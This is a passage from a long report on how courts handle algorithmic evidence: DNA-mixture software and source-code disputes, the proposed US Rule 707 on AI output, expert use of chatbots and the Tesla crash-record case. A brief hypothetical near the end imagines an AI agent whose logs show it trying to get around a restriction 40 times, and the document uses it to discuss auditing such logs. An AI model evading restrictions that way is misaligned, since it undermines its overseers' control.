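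The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not include even this narrower change. Most of the rules took effect on 5 October 2026, but they do not amend the part on hearsay, where the committee had planned to put the change. In September, seventeen months after the deadline for responses to its call for evidence, the ministry was still promising on its page to publish a summary of them, and the presumption remained in force.

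## DNA-mixture software and the dispute over validation and source code

When a swab from a gun holds DNA from several people, laboratories use software to calculate how strongly the result points to one suspect, and courts rely on that figure. It has no correct value to compare it with, unlike Horizon's figures, which someone with enough records could have checked against delivery notes and receipts. Two widely used programs are TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, developed by government laboratories in New Zealand and South Australia.

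Both are statistical models that specialists designed by hand, whereas most current AI learns its method from examples. But the disputes about them resemble those about AI. Courts have had to decide how to test a program whose results nobody can check by hand, and whether its owner may keep the code secret.

### From a swab to a likelihood ratio

A DNA profile records the lengths of short repeated stretches of DNA at about twenty places, called loci, on the chromosomes. At each locus a person inherits one version, or allele, from each parent. The laboratory extracts the DNA, copies it millions of times and separates the fragments by length. The result is a chart that shows each allele as a peak, and a taller peak generally means more DNA. Three or more alleles at a locus suggest that more than one person contributed.

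According to the Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a ruling on STRmix evidence in a quadruple-murder case, analysts working by hand can rarely interpret anything more complex than a simple two-person mixture. The peaks in a DNA profile don't show who left them, and contributors may share alleles. When there is little DNA, some alleles don't appear (drop-out) and contamination adds stray ones (drop-in). Copying the DNA also creates small false peaks next to real ones (stutter).

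The programs deal with this by trying out a very large number of explanations. In outline, STRmix works like this:

1. The analyst discards peaks below a set height, removes obvious artefacts and estimates how many people contributed.
2. The program proposes an explanation: a pair of alleles for each contributor at each locus, the share of the DNA that each person left, and how badly it has degraded.
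3. It calculates how probable the observed peaks would be if that explanation were true.
4. It changes the explanation slightly and repeats the calculation, tending to keep changes that improve the fit. Statisticians call this technique Markov chain Monte Carlo. STRmix runs eight such searches at once, and after a warm-up period it counts how often each combination of alleles comes up. The counts become weights between 0 and 1.
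5. It then compares how well the suspect's alleles explain the peaks with how well a random person's would.

In a simplified, invented example of the last step, one locus has tall peaks at alleles 12 and 14 and a short peak at 16. The main contributor is probably 12,14. The minor contributor has a 16 and perhaps a second allele hidden under one of the tall peaks. The 12 peak is slightly taller than the 14 peak, so the software gives the most weight to 12,16 for the minor contributor.

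| Minor contributor's alleles | Weight | Share of the population | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 16 | 0.6 | 5% | 0.030 |
| 14, 16 | 0.3 | 8% | 0.024 |
| 16, 16 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 |

The last column adds up to 0.055, which measures how well a random person would explain the peaks. For a suspect with 12,16, the ratio at this locus is 0.6 ÷ 0.055, or about 11. For a suspect with 16,16, it is less than 2. The program multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so if two programs differed by a factor of 1.7 in the same direction at each of 21 loci, their final ratios would differ by a factor of about 69,000.

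Many choices affect the weights. The analyst estimates the number of contributors, and the laboratory sets the minimum peak height when it validates its instruments. The developers of STRmix help each laboratory set values for effects such as stutter. Someone also has to choose which population's allele frequencies to use and decide whether the alternative contributor might be a relative of the suspect. The code contains further assumptions.

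### What a ratio of 10,000 means

The result is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed peaks if the suspect contributed, divided by their probability if an unknown, unrelated person contributed instead. A ratio of 10,000 means the peaks are 10,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed. It doesn't mean the suspect is 10,000 times more likely than not to have contributed.

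The probability that the suspect contributed to the DNA mixture depends on both the likelihood ratio and the prior odds, which are the odds that the suspect contributed, judged on everything except the DNA. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the DNA evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

| Prior odds | Odds after a ratio of 10,000 | Probability that the suspect contributed |
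|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 10 to 1 | about 91% |
| 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 10 | about 9% |

The second row might describe a suspect whom police found by searching a database, with no other evidence against him, in a city where 100,000 other people could have touched the gun. If one person in 10,000 would fit the peaks as well as he does, about ten of those 100,000 would too. He is then one of eleven candidates, which gives the same 9%.

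Even the 91% concerns only whose DNA is in the sample, not whether that person is guilty. People leave DNA on things they touch and can carry someone else's from one surface to another. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch may give similar likelihood ratios, although their relevance to a crime may differ greatly.

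Judges make this mistake as well as jurors. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, wrote that the ratio in effect "compares the probability of his guilt against a presumption of innocence". In the Caneiro case, the Superior Court of New Jersey correctly explained that a likelihood ratio is incomplete without a prior probability. But it described a ratio of 9,730 for one member of the family as meaning that this person was 9,730 times more likely to have contributed than an unknown person.

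That ratio came from a test that a defence lawyer ran during cross-examination. He used STRmix to analyse a sample from which the private laboratory Bode had originally excluded this person with more than 99% confidence. The result favoured including them, but was below the level at which Bode reports a ratio. Bode's analyst, who at first feared she had made a mistake, explained that the laboratory used to exclude people by eye at loci where one allele was only a placeholder, but had since stopped. The lawyer could expose the problem because he had the data and a working copy of the program.

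### One sample, two programs

In a federal drug case in California, STRmix and TrueAllele gave very different results for the same DNA sample. Thompson (2023) compared them in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*. Both results supported the defendant's claim that his DNA was not in the sample, but STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of that claim, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

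This time the prosecution, with Thompson as an adviser, wanted the DNA evidence kept out. The judge never ruled on the question. The prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge, and the case ended in a plea agreement.

Thompson examined the results locus by locus and traced the gap to differences in the programs' minimum peak heights, modelling assumptions and estimates of how much DNA each contributor had left. TrueAllele also used what he called an ad hoc procedure to assign ratios at some loci. He concluded that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and that laboratories need to validate the programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

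The developers of both programs attributed the difference mainly to the data. Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's main developer, wrote a commentary on Thompson's paper with Butt and Wilson (2023). They reported that TrueAllele had used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24. The STRmix group made a similar point in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023). Both groups then ran STRmix again with different minimum peak heights, measured in relative fluorescence units (rfu).

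| Analysis | Minimum peak height | Ratio in favour of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin and colleagues | 90 rfu | 3.35 |
| STRmix, as first reported | 40 rfu | 24 |
| STRmix group's rerun, two contributors | 25 rfu | 125,000 |
| STRmix group's rerun, three contributors | 25 rfu | 20 |
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin and colleagues | 20 rfu | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin and colleagues | 10 rfu | 4.8 million |
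| STRmix group's rerun, three contributors | 10 rfu | 4 |
| TrueAllele, as first reported | about 10 peaks per locus | 1.2 to 16.7 million |

These reruns support the developers' explanation, since STRmix comes close to TrueAllele when it has more of the data. They also support Thompson's conclusion, because at 25 rfu, assuming three contributors instead of two cuts the ratio from 125,000 to 20. The STRmix group saw no sign of a third contributor but accepted that nobody could rule one out.

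Perlin and colleagues concluded that more data gives more information, but their own figures don't entirely support this. When they lowered the minimum peak height from 20 to 10 rfu, the number of peaks rose from 38 to 54, but the likelihood ratio fell from 30.5 million to 4.8 million. Very small peaks may come from real DNA or from noise, and the ratio alone cannot show which.

Thompson recommended that analysts rerun such samples with other settings and report any large differences. The STRmix group objected in a letter that this would leave an analyst with as many as twelve numbers and no way to tell which is best, and would tempt people to pick the one they liked. The group compared the differing results to the forecasts of two weather forecasters who disagree. In its view, the disagreement shows only that forecasts can differ, and one needs the forecasters' past records to know whom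 to believe.

The worry about shopping for a favorable result is reasonable, but a laboratory could address it by fixing the alternative settings in advance and reporting every result. The fact-finder would still not know which number was best, but would know that one defensible analysis gives 24 and another gives a figure in the millions.

Another problem with the original report was that its analyst gave the lower end of the range of plausible ratios. This normally favors the defendant because it understates a match, but when the evidence points away from the suspect, it exaggerates the exclusion. STRmix did not show its users the upper end, and its developers said they were considering adding it.

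### The case for relying on validation

Developers argue that courts should judge these programs by their results on samples whose contributors are known. The Appellate Division doubted that this was possible, because no likelihood ratio has a true value to compare it with. That is correct for a single ratio, but researchers can test whether a program's ratios are right across many comparisons. If the model is sound, no more than one non-contributor in 10,000 should receive a ratio of 10,000 or higher. Researchers can mix DNA from volunteers, compare the mixture with the profiles of many people who did not contribute, and count how many receive a ratio that high.

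STRmix and TrueAllele have both undergone considerable testing. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 31 laboratories tested STRmix on 2,825 mixtures and found consistent performance. Prosecutors in the Caneiro case counted 84 US laboratories that had validated STRmix for their own use. The Appellate Division counted 36 validation studies of TrueAllele, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals.

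It was less impressed by their independence, because Perlin, TrueAllele's developer, had written six of the seven published studies and advised on the seventh. PCAST had asked for evaluation by groups unconnected with the developer to establish foundational validity. It also wanted someone to check that the software correctly carried out the method, but none of the studies had examined the code.

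Most courts have nevertheless accepted validation as sufficient. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeal court reasoned that scientists could validate a program without seeing its code, and that disclosure could harm the company commercially. The court relied on two published studies and did not mention that Perlin was an author of both. Later courts cited *Foley*, and by 2021 eighteen had refused to order an independent review of TrueAllele's code. The Appellate Division called these rulings a "house of cards" because the later ones added little evidence of their own.

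Courts have continued to admit both programs. *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (Afroze, 2026) discusses *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), in which a federal appeal court reversed a ruling that had excluded STRmix. The court did not require separate error rates for mixtures of different complexity. Cybergenetics' list of favourable rulings, *TrueAllele® Admissibility*, includes a Connecticut decision from February 2026.

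### State v. Pickett and the terms of inspection

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Conventional analysis identified him as the main source of DNA in two samples from the mask. The samples from the revolver were unsuitable for that method, so prosecutors turned to the DNA-mixture software TrueAllele, which linked him to the gun.

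New Jersey's criminal courts still used the *Frye* test of general acceptance, and no court in the state had yet ruled on TrueAllele. Perlin testified for two days at a hearing on its reliability. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code (the instructions that programmers write and a computer carries out), along with the design documents, test results, bug reports and records of changes. TrueAllele's equations were public, but the defence wanted to know whether the program implemented them correctly.

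Cybergenetics regarded the code as a trade secret. It offered an inspection, but the two sides could not agree on the terms.

| | Cybergenetics' and the prosecution's terms | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Handwritten only | Typed notes, screenshots and extracts for the expert's report |
| Use of the code | Viewing on a supplied computer, under supervision | Viewing on a supplied computer, with any software needed to analyse it |
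| Penalty for a leak | Automatic liability of $1 million, even for negligence, and $3 million of insurance | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breach |
| Competitors | No access | No access |

The company dropped some of its early conditions, including one that made the expert hand over any notes. Nathaniel Adams, the defence's software expert, said he could not inspect the code rigorously without running it. Perlin estimated that reading the program's 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. He meant to show that reading the code was impractical, but the court took the estimate as evidence that supervised viewing under his company's terms was not a real inspection.

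The trial judge refused the defence's request, but the Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need for the code and related documents of a novel program of this kind can obtain them, and that Pickett had shown such a need. Judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific it is; how a court could protect the owner's property; and anything else peculiar to the case.

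The court answered the trade-secret objection with a protective order, which lets the other side use confidential material in the case and punishes anyone who discloses it elsewhere. The court reasoned that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, not to keep relevant evidence from defendants. Judges in civil cases regularly order companies to disclose code on such terms. The court cited a model order from the federal court for Northern California, which handles some of the country's most valuable patent disputes. That model order lets experts print parts of the code and imposes no automatic fine.

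The court left the exact terms to the trial judge and did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable. It noted that prosecutors would have just as strong a claim to the code if a defendant relied on TrueAllele to prove innocence.

### What inspection has found

The court relied heavily on the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that New York City's medical examiner had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. The city resisted disclosing the source code until a federal judge ordered it to. Reviewers found that the program dropped loci from its calculation, without alerting the user, when a sum of allele frequencies exceeded 0.97. The published descriptions and validation materials did not mention this step, which may have been added after a validation study. According to the court, it led the program to overstate the case against defendants. The city announced that it would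 phase out FST.

FST shows why validation can miss a fault. Test samples may rarely trigger a rule that applies only above 0.97, and tests of one version do not cover a step added later. Upturn, a technology policy group, told the court that the version of TrueAllele used against Pickett was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited. But the court relied on secondary sources for its account of FST and did not say how many reported ratios were wrong, or by how much.

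The STRmix errors are weaker evidence for code review. A coding error that came to light in 2015 had affected sixty criminal cases in Queensland, Australia. The computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews told the court that laboratories had to issue new ratios in 24 of those cases. According to the newspaper report the court cited, the old and new ratios appeared to be the same. Early in its opinion, the court credited code review with finding the errors, but it later conceded that testing had found them first. Within two weeks, STRmix (2021) published a notice saying that some briefs in the case had contained incorrect information about the program.

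John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, later testified that users had found all of its known coding errors, which he described as minor, and that code review had found none. Steven Myers, a criminologist, found three of the errors by redoing every calculation for individual samples in Microsoft Excel. This check requires the published equations and a detailed record of the program's output, but not the source code. It works only if the developer has described the method completely, and a description may leave something out, as FST's hidden step shows.

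In the Caneiro case, the defence did get access to STRmix. Its experts examined one version over three days in November 2022 and another version in May 2024, both under protective orders. According to the prosecution, they found no coding errors. The Superior Court of New Jersey remarked that the defence's computer scientists called a comprehensive review essential but had not completed one. The court admitted the evidence in March 2025, three years after the defence first moved to exclude it. By then New Jersey had replaced the *Frye* test with one similar to *Daubert*.

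The result does not show that access was pointless, since a defendant can only learn that a program has no obvious fault by inspecting it. But three days is very little time to review a complex program, and few defendants could pay for a complete review. A court could learn more for the same effort by giving the defence a working copy of the exact version used, a list of its known errors and the validation data. Experts could then test samples like the one in the case and read the parts of the code that produced odd results.

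### The NIST review

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published the most thorough recent assessment of the field in December 2024, after releasing a draft in 2021 and receiving 63 sets of comments. In the assessment, Butler and colleagues call this family of methods the best available tool for working out who contributed to a DNA mixture, but they say anyone using a program on a given case needs validation data from known samples of similar complexity.

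The review aimed to assess how reliable the methods are but reached no overall conclusion. One reason is that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio. An analyst assigns the ratio using particular data, models and assumptions, so competent analysts can arrive at different figures. Reliability also varies with the number of contributors, the amount of DNA and how many alleles the contributors share. Good average performance across thousands of mixtures is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable for a sample containing little DNA from four relatives.

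The review also found that publicly available validation data lacked the detail an outsider would need to judge reliability independently. Several laboratories invited NIST to look at their studies in private, but it declined because readers would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. Proficiency tests do not make up for the missing detail, since most use DNA from one person or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA.

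These findings weaken the argument that courts can rely on existing validation, but they do not show that the programs are inaccurate. Reading the source code would not supply the missing data. A defence expert who wants to know how STRmix performs on a three-person mixture in which one person contributed very little DNA needs the test results for such mixtures, including the failures.

### The case for interpretable models

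In *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023), Duke University law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that criminal courts should go beyond disclosure and insist on "glass box" models, whose workings people can follow. They call a model a "black box" if people cannot follow it, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret.

Garrett and Rudin mainly dispute the belief that a court must give up accuracy to get a model it can understand. Rudin's research suggests that black boxes are often no more accurate than understandable models on the kind of data criminal courts use. For example, a short list of rules based on age and criminal record can predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula. An understandable model also makes it easier to notice a wrong input. Garrett and Rudin conclude that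 the government should have to justify any use of a black box against a defendant.

The argument is strong for risk scores but harder to apply to DNA mixtures. The older manual methods are the easiest to follow, but they cannot handle most complex mixtures. Butler and colleagues also note that programs like STRmix use more of the data in a DNA profile than simpler approaches do. Nobody has shown that a short list of rules could replace these programs.

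Developers can also reply that their programs are already fairly open. The equations behind STRmix and TrueAllele are public, and an analyst can see the weight that STRmix gives to each combination of alleles at each locus. Monica Ghannam, who uses STRmix at a county laboratory in New Jersey, testified that it hides no information an analyst would need. This openness partly answers the objection about complexity but not the one about secrecy, because a program's code can depart from its published equations, as FST's did.

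Secrecy is also the easier problem to solve. EuroForMix is a similar program whose code anyone may read and run. According to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, its likelihood ratios for mixtures generally fall within a factor of ten of those from STRmix. This agreement makes it hard to argue that good results depend on secret code, although it does not prove either program right. A laboratory that used EuroForMix would have no trade secret to defend in court, but it would still have to show that the program works on mixtures like the one in the case.

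## The proposed US rule on AI output offered without an expert

In the DNA cases, an analyst presented the software's result, so the other side had someone to question. But a party can also offer an AI system's output without an expert. For example, a police officer who knows only how to operate a facial-recognition program may show the jury a match it produced. The US judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has studied this problem since 2023 and has drafted a new rule, Rule 707, to deal with it.

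### The gap in Rule 702

In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), explains that Rule 702 applies when a testifying expert relies on AI. The rule does not clearly apply when a party offers the output directly, with a certificate in place of a witness, or through someone who merely "pressed the button".

Other rules do little to fill the gap. In an April memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), its reporter, Daniel Capra, points out that no federal rule requires all evidence to be reliable. Only hearsay and expert testimony face special reliability rules. Other evidence has to be authentic, but a party only has to show enough for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. A judge may also exclude evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value, but when weighing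 that value, the judge has to assume that the jury will believe the evidence.

Capra's main recent example is *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a mail-theft case. A woman mailed an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her own home and traced it to the defendant's address. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tested it once by mailing it to her brother. A federal appeals court held that this was enough to admit the evidence. One successful test is very little evidence of how often a device gives the wrong location.

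### The 2025 draft and the public comments

The first draft of Rule 707 had two sentences. The first required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if Rule 702 would have applied to a witness giving the same opinion. The second exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

Public comment opened on 15 August 2025, according to *Judiciary Starts Rule Debate Spanning AI, Subpoenas, More* (Overley, 2025), and closed on 16 February 2026. Of the 59 comments Capra counted, three supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

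Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some feared that the rule would cover emails, truck drivers' electronic logs and their own letters to the committee. Capra replied that they had overlooked the condition about expert opinion, which an email program does not give. He was right about the text, but a rule that so many lawyers misread would probably have caused needless disputes in court. The New York City Bar Association suggested limiting the rule to "inferential" evidence, which would cover machines that draw conclusions but not those that only measure. That distinction is clearer than the one between simple and complex instruments.

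Others worried that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, praised the committee's goals in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) but argued that the rule's text would probably bring more unreliable evidence into trials. Capra answered that parties can already offer AI output without an expert and that the rule would make this harder.

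The US Department of Justice opposed the rule as redundant, because judges could use their existing powers, and premature, because supporters had only a handful of anecdotes. *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case, gives the first argument some support. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that European police had intercepted, relying only on a certificate to authenticate them. Defence experts said that AI had probably helped to produce the spreadsheets. The judge found the certificate insufficient under the ordinary authenticity rules. But those rules require a party to show that an item is what the party claims, not that its contents are correct, so another judge could easily have admitted the same files.

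People who work on criminal cases said the problem had already arisen. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said that prosecutors often rely on police officers who have learned to use a tool but don't know how it works. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. The ACLU and the New York City Bar both supported a rule but wanted it to require an expert. The disagreement about whether the problem had arisen may partly reflect different kinds of practice, since several of the lawyers who had never seen AI evidence without an expert worked on civil cases.

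### The May 2026 redraft, clause by clause

Capra prepared three new versions, and at its meeting on 7 May 2026 the committee preferred the second.

Clause (a) replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "a product of artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It also writes out Rule 702's four requirements. Some commenters wanted separate standards for AI because Rule 702 was written for human experts and does not mention training data. Capra objected that the test for the same tool would then depend on whether an expert relied on it. Rule 702 is flexible enough to make separate standards unnecessary, since a judge can find that output from a tool trained on unrepresentative data does not rest on sufficient data.

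Under clause (b), the party offering the output must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof. The draft's official note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

This expert has to satisfy the judge but does not have to appear before the jury. Andrea Roth, the law professor who first suggested the rule, assumed that a written statement could sometimes be enough. Jurors might therefore see the output even though the other side has no expert to question. The note suggests warning jurors that AI output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

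The first version would always have required an expert at the admissibility stage. The third would also have required one at trial, which Capra said would turn Rule 707 into Rule 702. He also doubted that a rule could specify what the expert had to say. An expert who told the jury only "I pushed the button and this report came out" might technically comply.

**Clause (c)** requires reasonable notice so that the other side has a fair opportunity to respond, but it sets no deadline. Notice does not guarantee access to the program, its test data or its code. The committee has left trade secrets to the bodies that write the rules of civil and criminal procedure. However, under the note, judges are to consider whether the opponent has received enough information, whether independent evaluators can use the system and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A company that refuses access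 could therefore make its customers' evidence harder to admit, although the opponent would gain no right to inspect the system.

**Clause (d)** exempts facts so well established that a court may accept them without proof, such as distances from Google Maps. The Justice Department objected that judges would differ over which technologies qualify.

**Clause (e)** takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 federal statute. It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". That definition is broad enough to include some programs that people wrote by hand. But Roth warned that judges might read "artificial intelligence" as meaning only machine learning, and so exclude software such as programs that calculate blood-alcohol levels.

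The definition would probably not have covered the Post Office's Horizon system, which did not make predictions. The rule targets unreliable inference, so it offers little protection against calculation errors in ordinary software.

### Can validation tests replace a witness?

The committee's hardest choice was whether to ever let good test results take the place of an expert. Those who would allow it point out that tests measure accuracy directly, while an expert may be able to explain how engineers trained a neural network without knowing how often it is wrong. An article that Capra summarised for the committee repeats a question from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust a new aircraft that comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe or one that has completed 100 flights safely.

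Most people would choose the second aircraft, but the example also shows how little a test can prove. One hundred flights without a crash are statistically consistent with a crash rate of almost 3%, which no airline would accept. If the flights took place in good weather, they are also weak evidence of the aircraft's safety in a storm.

The ACLU raised two further objections. First, the company selling a tool often writes the documents about its accuracy and has an incentive to overstate it. Second, a usually accurate tool can fail in a particular case, perhaps because someone didn't calibrate it or install an update. Validation studies cannot rule out such a failure, so a court would still need a record of the particular run and someone who can interpret it.

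Calling a witness doesn't guarantee that the evidence will be properly tested either. Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence in person at Seema Misra's trial, but her lawyers lacked the records they needed to challenge him. Cost is a stronger reason to require an expert. If a party can present AI output with studies and no witness, the other side may have to hire its own expert just to explain the weaknesses in that evidence to the jury. A defendant with little money may not be able to afford one.

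The redraft's compromise is therefore sensible if judges keep the exception narrow. They could limit it to tools that independent researchers have tested on similar cases, and require the party offering the output to disclose the full results and a record of the run that produced it. Few generative AI tools would qualify. The 2025 article Capra summarised found no published tests of such models that seemed likely to satisfy *Daubert*. The New York City Bar added that language models can answer the same question differently each time, and courts have yet to decide how much variation they will accept.

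### Treating AI statements as hearsay

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposed in 2026 that courts instead treat AI statements as hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The committee thought the hearsay rule probably did not apply to AI because the usual remedy, cross-examination, is impossible with an AI process.

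That reason is not conclusive, because courts also exclude statements by people who have died or disappeared, and they cannot be cross-examined either. The hearsay approach would exclude AI output by default, so a judge could keep out a chatbot's account of who caused an accident without assessing the model's error rate. The approach suits written answers like this, which read like a person's testimony.

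Treating AI output as hearsay works less well for a match score or a likelihood ratio, where the important question is how often the method is wrong. The federal rules also define a statement as something a person asserts, so the committee would probably have to amend them. The hearsay exceptions are a bigger problem. One admits records that a business makes routinely, unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy. If it covered AI, a company that ran the same unreliable program every day might get the output admitted more easily. Another admits statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, and to apply it a judge would need the same validation evidence that Rule 707 requires.

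Much evidence about AI behaviour would also fall outside the hearsay rule. Suppose a company's chatbot tells a customer that a dangerous product is safe. If the customer offers the message to prove that the chatbot sent it, the message is not hearsay, because the customer isn't claiming that it is true. Bellin's approach could usefully keep out AI-written conclusions offered without an expert, but courts would still need a reliability test for any evidence admitted under a hearsay exception.

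### The rule's prospects

The committee did not put the redraft out for public comment. Instead, it scheduled a symposium for October 2026. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, a paper from Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes the symposium's purpose as evaluating whether Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes were necessary and, if so, how to write them. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

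The project seems to be losing momentum. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it, amid worries about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. This is not a formal decision to abandon the rule. Judges can still ask the questions in the draft note when a party objects to AI evidence.

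### Experts who rely on chatbots

An expert witness helps a court assess AI output only if the expert can explain how the AI produced it. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute, an expert used Microsoft Copilot to check his damages calculation. He could not remember what he had typed, identify the sources Copilot had used or explain how it reached its answer. When the court entered the same question into Copilot more than once, it got a different figure each time. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable, either in general or for this task.

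In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal court excluded an expert's declaration because he had used an AI tool to help draft it and had not noticed that it contained invented citations. Anyone could have found that error by looking up the references, whereas the expert in *Weber* left nothing for others to check.

Courts sometimes allow testimony from experts who have used a chatbot. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an engineer concluded that a wood-splitting tool was defectively designed, then asked ChatGPT to confirm his finding. The court allowed his testimony because it rested on his own analysis and decades of experience. The ruling was reasonable, but jurors should not treat ChatGPT's confirmation as a second opinion, because nobody had shown that it could assess a tool's design.

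### Using one AI system to analyse another's records

An investigator may use a second AI system to search an AI agent's logs when there are far too many entries to read. Capra expects courts to see AI summaries of large bodies of evidence by the time any rule takes effect. At the May meeting, Owens and Roth used the example of Cellebrite, a program that police use to examine phones. They suggested that copying a phone's contents may not need an expert, but that using AI to work out which of the owner's contacts matter most is analysis and should meet Rule 702's standards.

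A copied log is a record, so the party offering it mainly has to show that it is complete and unaltered, whereas a report that the agent "tried to get around a restriction 40 times" is a conclusion. If the investigator testifies as an expert, Rule 702 applies to the analysis, including the use of the second AI system. If a manager submits the report without an expert, it falls into the gap that Rule 707 was meant to close.

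An investigator can make such a report much easier to test than a facial match, because it can be checked against the original records. Suppose the second system reads 10,000 log entries and flags 40. Both sides can read those 40 and decide whether the report describes each one correctly. Finding what the system missed is harder. The investigator could read a random sample of 300 of the remaining 9,960 entries. Even if none of them showed the behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, so the system might have missed about 100 entries, more than twice as many as it found. The report should therefore present 40 as the number of entries the system found rather than the total.

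The investigator should also keep the exact instructions, the model's version and settings, the files it read and every answer it gave, including those from abandoned runs. Weber's expert did not keep these records. With them, the other side can repeat the analysis, or read the logs without using AI.

The Justice Department warned that a party might need two experts under Rule 707, one to show that the AI tool is reliable and another to interpret its results. Investigators could face the same difficulty under Rule 702, because someone who understands the agent's logs may know little about the tool that searched them. The tool's reliability matters less if the investigator reads the flagged entries and bases an opinion on those. But a claim that the agent never took some other action still depends on how much the tool missed.

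## The recovered crash record in Benavides v. Tesla

An opposing expert can check an analysis against the original records only if someone produces them. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal lawsuit in Miami over a fatal crash, Tesla said for more than a year that it did not have the most important record. The plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The system limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator. At 62 mph he dropped his phone, reached down for it and drove through a stop sign at a T-junction. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing near it. Naibel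 Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who also sued Tesla. Two of their claims against Tesla reached a jury: that Autopilot's design was defective, and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers of its limits. On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, gives the breakdown.

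### What the car recorded

The two sides agreed on much of what the car's software registered. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the software detected the stop sign, the painted line at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. The car did not warn McGee of these obstacles or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact. The car displayed a visual alert but recorded no reason for the shutoff.

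The fullest record of those seconds was a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Tesla's system normally handles one:

1. After a crash, the car's computer gathers the relevant data into a single package, known as a TAR file.
2. It compresses the package and sends it to Tesla over the air.
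3. Tesla's servers unpack it and spread the files across a storage system. One index lists them by the identity number of the car's Autopilot computer, and another by trip.
4. Tesla can then use the files to make an "augmented video", which is camera footage with the software's detections drawn on it.

The upload took about three minutes, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, a trade-press article that is hostile to Tesla but quotes the trial transcript. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking a file normally removes only the entry that points to it. The contents stay in memory until the computer overwrites them.

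### How the plaintiffs found the file

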